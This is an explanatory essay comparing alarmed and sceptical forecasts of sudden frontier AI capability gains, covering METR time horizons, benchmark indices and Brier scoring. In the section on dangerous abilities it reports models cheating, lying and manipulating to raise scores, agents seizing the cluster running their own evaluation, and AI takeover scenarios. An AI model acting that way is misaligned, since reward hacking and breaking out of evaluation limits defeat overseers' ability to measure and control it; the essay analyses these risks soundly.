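# Testing Competing Forecasts of Sudden Gains in Frontier AI Capability

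## What a sudden capability gain is, and how a forecast of one is scored

Forecasters disagree about how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, will acquire dangerous abilities. Some expect a sudden jump, perhaps within a year or two. Others expect fast but steady progress that is slow to change much outside the laboratory. The two camps moved further apart in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were improving at very roughly twice their earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reported only a slight speedup on a similar measure. Mother Jones magazine gathered the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors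 so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power, now seemed likely in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government. Ramez Naam answered in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the alarming projections rest on tests. He estimated that in real research work inside OpenAI and Google, the models succeed four times in five only on jobs that would take a person 9 to 16 minutes.

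### Three things people call a shock

The disagreement is partly about words, because "capability shock" has no settled definition and people use it in at least three ways. Some mean that a new model scores far above the trend of earlier models on the same test. A trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress on a fixed measure, is a stronger claim and takes longer to establish, since one high score may be a fluke. Others mean a gain that forecasters did not expect. Still others mean a sudden effect in the world, such as a wave of cyberattacks or layoffs, regardless of earlier test results.

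A gain in capability, the surprise of observers and the effects on society don't always occur together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that by the company's own account performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. The frontier stayed roughly where it was, yet Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call DeepSeek's debut a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The paper also gives the older example of the Soviet Union, which exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected it, though the United States had possessed such bombs since 1945. An ability can also arrive long before its effects. Most American households got electric light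 almost seventy years after Edison's bulb.

The same gain can also surprise some observers more than others. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly.

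Langan Riekhof and Lin include effects in their definition of a strategic technological surprise, which unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They concede that this makes the label somewhat discretionary, since policymakers' reactions help decide whether an event qualifies. The definition may suit planners, but it is awkward for checking forecasts because a government could turn a non-event into a shock by overreacting. A capability shock can be defined more tightly as a gain in what frontier models can do that comes earlier or is larger than most forecasters' stated ranges allowed. Jumps in scores and sudden effects can then be named separately.

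### Benchmarks and saturation

A gain has to be measured before anyone can say it exceeded every forecaster's range. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. It is just as common for a test to be too hard to tell models apart. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Researchers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line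 through them.

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model in a test that sets its tools, its memory and how many attempts it gets. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### The time horizon

METR worked around saturation by grading tasks on how long they take people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) popularized the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs.

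Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, divides the calculation into three steps. Researchers first time human experts on a range of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours. A review on the blog emptysqua.re adds a detail that is easy to miss: METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Those who gave up or ran past the eight-hour limit drop out of the average, so the hardest tasks may look shorter than they are. Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near certain success on the shortest tasks and sinks towards zero on the longest. Written in terms of odds, the curve is

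odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The last step is to read off the task length at the chosen success rate. When t equals h the odds are even, which is a 50% chance. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

Whether Claude Opus 4.5 was a jump depends on the choice of threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The first figure was a record, but the second was about the same as for older models. Putting both figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a third.

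In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and he regards unreliability as the central weakness of these systems. The 80% line partly addresses his objection, though he would also like to see 95% or 99%.

Estimates of long time horizons are also noisy. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) acknowledges that METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In November METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according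 to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, takes another route. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which it combines statistically from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who suppose that

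score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is again an S-curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Nobody observes C or D directly, so the researchers searched for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers fixed it relative to one benchmark. The published index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

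A made-up benchmark shows why this helps with sudden gains. If α is 2 and models improve in one-unit steps, from two units below the benchmark's difficulty to two units above it, their scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the scores would report a sudden gain in the middle and a plateau at the end, although the models' underlying capability improved at a constant rate.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their overall score predicts and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues also tested their method for spotting an acceleration on artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast. When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the method detected the change within two to three months. On data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38%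 of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, and any claimed doubling of the growth rate that rests on such an index alone seems best treated the same way.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To call one gain a leap and another a small step, we need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, we can use benchmarks to rank models but not to show that progress sped up in any absolute sense, only that it sped up on a particular measure. A forecast can still be scored as long as the forecaster names the measure in advance.

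### Scoring a probability

To be checkable, a forecast question needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline and someone to judge the answer. The question is resolved when the judge determines its true answer under those rules. Suppose a question had asked whether any model would have a 50% horizon above 24 hours by the end of February 2026. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 is below 24 hours, but its confidence interval extends well above that. A careful question writer would specify beforehand whether the central estimate or the confidence interval determines the answer.

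Once a question resolves, the standard penalty is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, an alarmed forecaster gives each of ten predicted breakthroughs a 60% chance, and a sceptic gives each a 10% chance. Three of the ten happen. The table also includes a third forecaster, who gives each a 30% chance.

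| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Average over the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (alarmed) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10% (sceptic) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The sceptic beats the alarmed forecaster overall, despite a heavy penalty on each of the three events that happened. Because errors are squared, a forecaster who states p for an event whose real chance is q can expect a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction raises the average penalty, and forecasters do best to state the probability they believe.

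The forecaster who said 30% was also well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. Calibration doesn't require knowing which events will happen. This forecaster had no idea which three breakthroughs would arrive, and someone who did know could have had a perfect score of zero. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions because one outcome can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong.

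### Why the score comes too late

Sudden and dangerous gains are rare, and the Brier score is poor at telling forecasters apart on rare events. Suppose the alarmed forecaster now puts a 10% chance on an AI-caused disaster within the year, and the sceptic 2%. If no disaster happens, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.0004, so the sceptic scores better, even though both expected a year without one. For the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error, a common bar for ruling out luck, the pair would need about 50 such independent questions if the sceptic's 2% is correct, and about 225 if the alarmed forecaster's 10% is. Independent questions are also hard to find, because many of the feared events become more likely together if AI greatly speeds up its own development, and most become less likely together if it doesn't.

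Few of the field's forecasts have been resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists this among the field's main defects, along with loose definitions. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound nearly alike, but the medians are 69 years apart. Different wordings of a single definition can also move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

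The warnings of November 2026 are imprecise in the same way. Christiano's has a date, which many warnings don't, but it says "reasonable chance" and "very large numbers" without figures for either, so no one could give it a Brier score next May. Kokotajlo names a year for an event that has no agreed test. Neither man was writing for a forecasting tournament. A warning may also look wrong because a government acted on it and prevented the disaster.

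Governments have to choose their rules before forecasts about 2030 can be scored. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls their position an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed to serious harm. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

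## The case that alarm is warranted

People who expect a sudden and dangerous acceleration usually argue from a series of claims rather than one striking test score. They expect AI systems to do most of the work of AI research soon, and the better systems that result to speed up the research again. They think nothing will stop this loop soon, and that these systems will have dangerous abilities before anyone has adequate safeguards. They also expect outsiders to see little of this, because the companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

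Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, summarized the case for alarm in Dwarkesh Patel's late-November podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel had described Kokotajlo's view as the belief that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

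### AI takes over the research

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would give up. The automated coder milestone is reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The superhuman AI researcher milestone requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company is likely to test either preference, so people could still argue over whether a milestone had been reached.

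In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track the part above 1 and assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2 for today's uplift (u), 20 for the uplift that an automated coder would provide (U) and 5 months for the doubling time (d). With those values, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

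The forecast's main weakness is u, the uplift from AI, because nobody has measured it well. In an April survey, Anthropic's own staff put their uplift at about 4 on average, which would move the date up to autumn 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who thought AI would help them were less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. Kokotajlo's guess lies between the two, and the forecasters think the staff probably overestimate.

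Writing code is also only part of research. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as the limiting factor that forecasters now discuss most, because companies still need people for their better ideas. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste. However, the tasks in that evaluation had verifiable answers, and a researcher choosing next year's direction has nothing comparable to check the choice against.

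### The loop and what could stop it

In August, some AI company leaders said their technology had reached the point where machines start to speed up their own development, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). They are well placed to know, but they also have products to sell.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who appeared with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives the clearest description of the loop, though he doubts that it will run far. He asks listeners to imagine that computing power and the supply of data not generated by AI both stay fixed. Better AI then uses those resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. This is usually called a software-only singularity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges of such a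 period, makes the broader claim that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

Automating research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and all the doublings happen within two years unless a physical limit stops them. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the intervals are 12, 15 and about 19 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

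So the alarmed view needs the intervals to keep shrinking for a good while, which depends on bottlenecks. METR saw no significant ones at Anthropic for the coming 12 months, though Mowshowitz also quotes METR's admission that its assessment changed several times as new details came in. Eli Lifland of AI Futures suspects that a shortage of good data would slow progress a little where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. His fellow forecaster Brendan Halstead thinks that progress towards an automated coder may stall on "epistemics and alignment", for example if AI wrote excellent code but nobody could trust its account of what the code did. He also allows that some steps may have to happen in sequence, however clever the researchers are.

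Kokotajlo expects many of AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear once progress accelerates. That may be right, but it assumes the acceleration is already under way. The same weaknesses might keep it from starting.

### Dangerous abilities before safeguards

A fast loop would be frightening mainly if nobody could control what it produced. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the feedback-based training that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures on this problem in November. In the published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

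Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. He thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences. The hack is good evidence that agents will break out of their limits in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that they would go on to seek power for its own sake.

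More capable successors might close that gap, and the alarmed forecasters expect little time to prepare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If such a system designs its successor, it may pass on its faults or add to them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR quoted in *Mother Jones*, expects systems that have been through this loop of AI improving AI to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower human civilisation easily in a conflict.

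Christiano also worries about theft. In the interview that Mowshowitz covers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he argues that a company that built a very powerful system and withheld it for safety reasons might well lose it to a leak or to thieves. He therefore thinks a slowdown in the middle of the loop would be painful, and he would rather have one now, while security catches up.

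Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers disaster from AI plausible but not inevitable. His January 2026 essay, as summarised by Semafor, named three routes to it: AI could seize power, autocratic states could use it for repression, and individuals could use it to make biological weapons. Someone who wanted a bioweapon could make one with help from a model with enough knowledge, even if the AI were not misaligned and there were no intelligence explosion, so a person could reject the whole argument about the loop and still be alarmed.

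### What outsiders cannot see

Companies use new models internally before anyone else gets them. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Six weeks is a modest lead at today's pace, but at the speed Erdil describes (ten years of progress in six months), it would amount to more than two years of today's progress.

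The companies can also get more out of a given model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that they run their own AI with about 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary user can afford. This difference helps explain why people inside and outside the laboratories can form such different impressions of the same system. Wildeford adds that the recent acceleration shows up only when the data include unreleased models.

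Secrecy makes the case for alarm hard to check as well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether it strengthens or weakens that case. Cotra, who finds the evidence alarming, told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

### Who expects what, and when

METR's report moved several of these forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues worked out that progress at Anthropic was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from about 2030 to 2027.

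The group used several methods to get its new dates. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line puts the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full simulation of AI progress that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

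The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information from Anthropic, either through METR or through the company's own charts and surveys, so an error in that information would shift them all together. The February date is the least reliable because it rests on the few simulated futures that the forecasters had thought improbable in August. It moves later when the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

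Most of the alarmed forecasters expect the danger within a year or two, but some think it could take much longer. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, expects AI to match Albert Einstein, though maybe not in the next few years. He told Fortune (2026) to think about the next 20 years.

| Forecaster | What may happen | How likely | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated in 2027 | slightly over 50% | Patel |
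| AI Futures forecasters | AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster | Lifland and colleagues |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government by about November 2027 | 1 in 3 | Mowshowitz |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | under 50%, but not far under | Mowshowitz |
| Amodei | World-transforming AI by about early 2028 | "could" happen, no figure | Semafor |
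| Hinton | AI that matches Einstein within 20 years | expected, no figure | Fortune |

Cotra is missing from the table because she gave no probability. She wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that describes the result of a simple extrapolation, not necessarily her own forecast.

The AI Futures figures and Christiano's both assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a serious pause would leave those forecasts untested rather than refuted. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. That figure has no deadline, so multiplying it by his 1 in 3 estimate would not give his probability of disaster by next November.

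Christiano's alarm carries some extra weight because he came to it late. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz notes that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, so the main change is in how soon he expects them.

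Still, these people's views are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano all drew on METR's report, Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. Mother Jones found that even people who fear an AI takeover generally agree that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. Mowshowitz shares most of the group's worries but thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

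### Late warnings and false ones

A forecaster can think disaster is much less likely than Christiano does and still want precautions now, because a needless precaution may do far less harm than a disaster that nobody prepared for.

Let p be the chance of a disaster in some period, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Acting is worthwhile when

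p × r × L > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the disaster would cost 100 units, and that the precaution costs 1 unit and halves the expected loss.

| Chance of disaster | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 |

The precaution breaks even at a probability of 2%, so a forecaster who estimates 10% and another who estimates 30% should both support it.

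Governments could wait for better evidence if danger grew slowly, since small harms would come first and they could respond to them. In a fast loop, the large harms might follow only weeks later. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If governments are that slow, they have to start acting before they have better evidence.

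The p in the formula is the chance of disaster, which may be much smaller than the chance of superintelligence. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 15% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, has a p of 1.5%, just below the break-even point. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil agrees that the world needs a serious plan but thinks it is too early to pause.

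A pause could also do far more than 1 unit of harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists what rapid progress might bring, including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough wealth to give everyone the living standard of today's billionaires. If delaying these benefits does 10 units of harm, the break-even point rises to 20%. The usual reply is that a pause only postpones the benefits, whereas nobody can undo a takeover. That reply is strong for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die before a cure arrives. Defenders of the argument also can't solve the problem by making L as large as they like, since a big enough loss would justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster.

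False alarms also make people stop listening, a problem the AI Futures Project has already run into. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. In December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The next month, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the delay of a "doom timeline". The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he expected the full automation of AI research in 2027. Each revision may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but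 to someone who sees only the headlines, it can look as if the predicted date of doomsday keeps changing.

The formula can include this cost. Suppose that if this year passes safely, the chance of disaster next year will be 20%, and acting then would save 10 units at a cost of 1, a net gain of 9. Suppose also that a false alarm this year halves the chance that anyone acts next year. The false alarm then loses 4.5 units of that gain, in addition to the 1 unit spent on the precaution, and the break-even probability for sounding the alarm this year rises from 2% to about 10%. Kokotajlo and Christiano give probabilities well above that, but a forecaster who gives 5% would do better to wait.

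Forecasters can protect their credibility with careful readers by stating probabilities and conditions and revising them openly in both directions, as the AI Futures Project does. This probably won't work with people who remember only that disaster was predicted for 2027. It helps more to choose precautions that are useful whether or not the early forecasts are right. Mowshowitz holds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would leave, or if it fails when the crucial events come late. Better security at the laboratories passes both tests. It costs far less than a pause, protects against ordinary thieves too, and would still have been worthwhile if no intelligence explosion had come by 2028. An immediate pause is harder to defend in this way, because much of its value depends on the early dates being right.

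## The case that alarm is overstated

Many people who study AI think the early dates are wrong, for different reasons. Some think AI is improving no faster than before. Others accept the test scores but doubt that they reveal much about real work, or expect companies and governments to take decades to put AI to full use. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, believes that today's methods will run out before AI reaches human-level intelligence. Some critics think the warnings mainly help AI companies sell shares and products.

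Sceptics often combine these arguments, although they are not always consistent with each other. For instance, if benchmarks are a poor measure of real ability, then a steady rise in a benchmark index is weak evidence that real ability is growing steadily.

### Progress on its old trend

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, and many people on social media concluded that AI had leapt ahead. Marcus thought they were panicking over one narrow measure. He pointed to a chart by Naam in which Mythos was not far off the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers much more than METR's software tasks. The leap was doubtful even on METR's own chart. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post that expresses little doubt that Mythos is a big deal, describes the model's 50% horizon as on trend.

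In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Mythos scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considers solid incremental progress. The gain can look more dramatic because the failure rate fell by about half, and points near the top of a test are harder to gain.

Marcus also objects to extending the curves. A baby may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doing so until college. At that rate, a baby born at seven and a half pounds would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. He expects AI to run into limits too, such as shortages of energy and chips.

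He is surely right that the doubling must end, but the baby analogy doesn't show when. METR's 80% chart, which Naam reproduces in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to a few hours for Mythos, or eleven to twelve doublings. Someone who had used the analogy after the first five to argue that the doubling was about to end would have been wrong.

Progress can be on trend and still be fast. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates a new, faster trend from early 2024, so a model on the line in 2026 is already on the steeper one. His review of several measures found that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Todd also notes that Anthropic has its own version of the index, probably built on more benchmarks. METR's November report relied on that version,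 so Marcus's argument from May needs to be re-examined.

### Tests that are easier than work

Naam mainly objects to how researchers choose test tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones that fill a working day. The human completion times can also mislead, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. A task charted at ten hours could therefore take one hour for the person who would normally do it. Naam also finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between projections from METR's chart and task lengths inside OpenAI and Google.

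Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier article by Marcus and Ernest Davis, questions the scale of task times. METR's chart gave two minutes as the time to count the words in a passage, but that depends on the passage. Marcus and Davis suggest that GPT-4's 50% horizon could be 30 seconds on one reasonable set of such tasks and 20 minutes on another. They also ask where songwriting would go on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on *Hallelujah* on and off for about five years.

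The mix of tasks is arbitrary, which is a good reason not to claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do anything a person can do in two hours. Comparisons between models are less affected, since all the models face the same tasks. A newer model that does better on them has improved at something, even if the number of minutes means little.

Naam concedes that if ability is growing exponentially, a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would close it in a little over two years, so a constant gap would push back the dates in the alarming forecasts without refuting them. His conclusion therefore depends on his claim that the gap is widening.

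Marcus made a testable guess that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the work in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of jobs that people do online.

### Slow adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on what models can do than on how long a society takes to use them. They expect AI to change the economy about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and about as gradually, because organisations have to learn to trust it and rebuild their work around it. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

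In September 2026 Narayanan applied this reasoning to AI research, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was doing. He argued that delegating a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and that a company that automates many tasks hasn't automated the process that connects them. Even automating that process, he argued, wouldn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion.

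He offers software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and software engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

Narayanan's explanation is that people keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this can matter. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, then

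overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. The whole job then goes only about 3.6 times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at their old speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole job would go ten times as fast. These calculations assume that the steps happen one after another and that nobody finds a way to skip the human ones.

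A tenfold speed-up would still alarm most people, and the limit disappears if AI also takes over the last 10%. Narayanan sees this danger and thinks the human bottleneck helps people stay in control. He considers a fully closed loop of self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

So far the job market looks more like his picture than the alarmed one. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision.

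But slow adoption protects people less well from harm than from unemployment. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system that a criminal can use immediately. Slow adoption makes things worse when defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) describes companies as woefully unprepared for a recent surge in attacks by AI agents.

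### Methods that may run out

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. LeCun thinks large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger, because they learn mostly from text and don't understand the physical world.

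He supports this with a comparison in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 100 terabytes from sight alone.

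The comparison shows how much of the world never reaches a text-trained model, but bytes are a crude measure of learning. What people see changes little from one moment to the next, and children born blind still learn to reason. LeCun's conclusion is also compatible with considerable danger, since a model that couldn't load a dishwasher might still be very good at breaking into computers.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes an argument about data that doesn't depend on vision. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Kokotajlo expects future systems to need far less data, but that wouldn't help where the data doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't supply that data either, since automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

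Marcus thinks something similar has already shaped recent progress. He credits much of it to added tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a passage in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. That may be true for the parts of AI research where experiments give quick, clear results.

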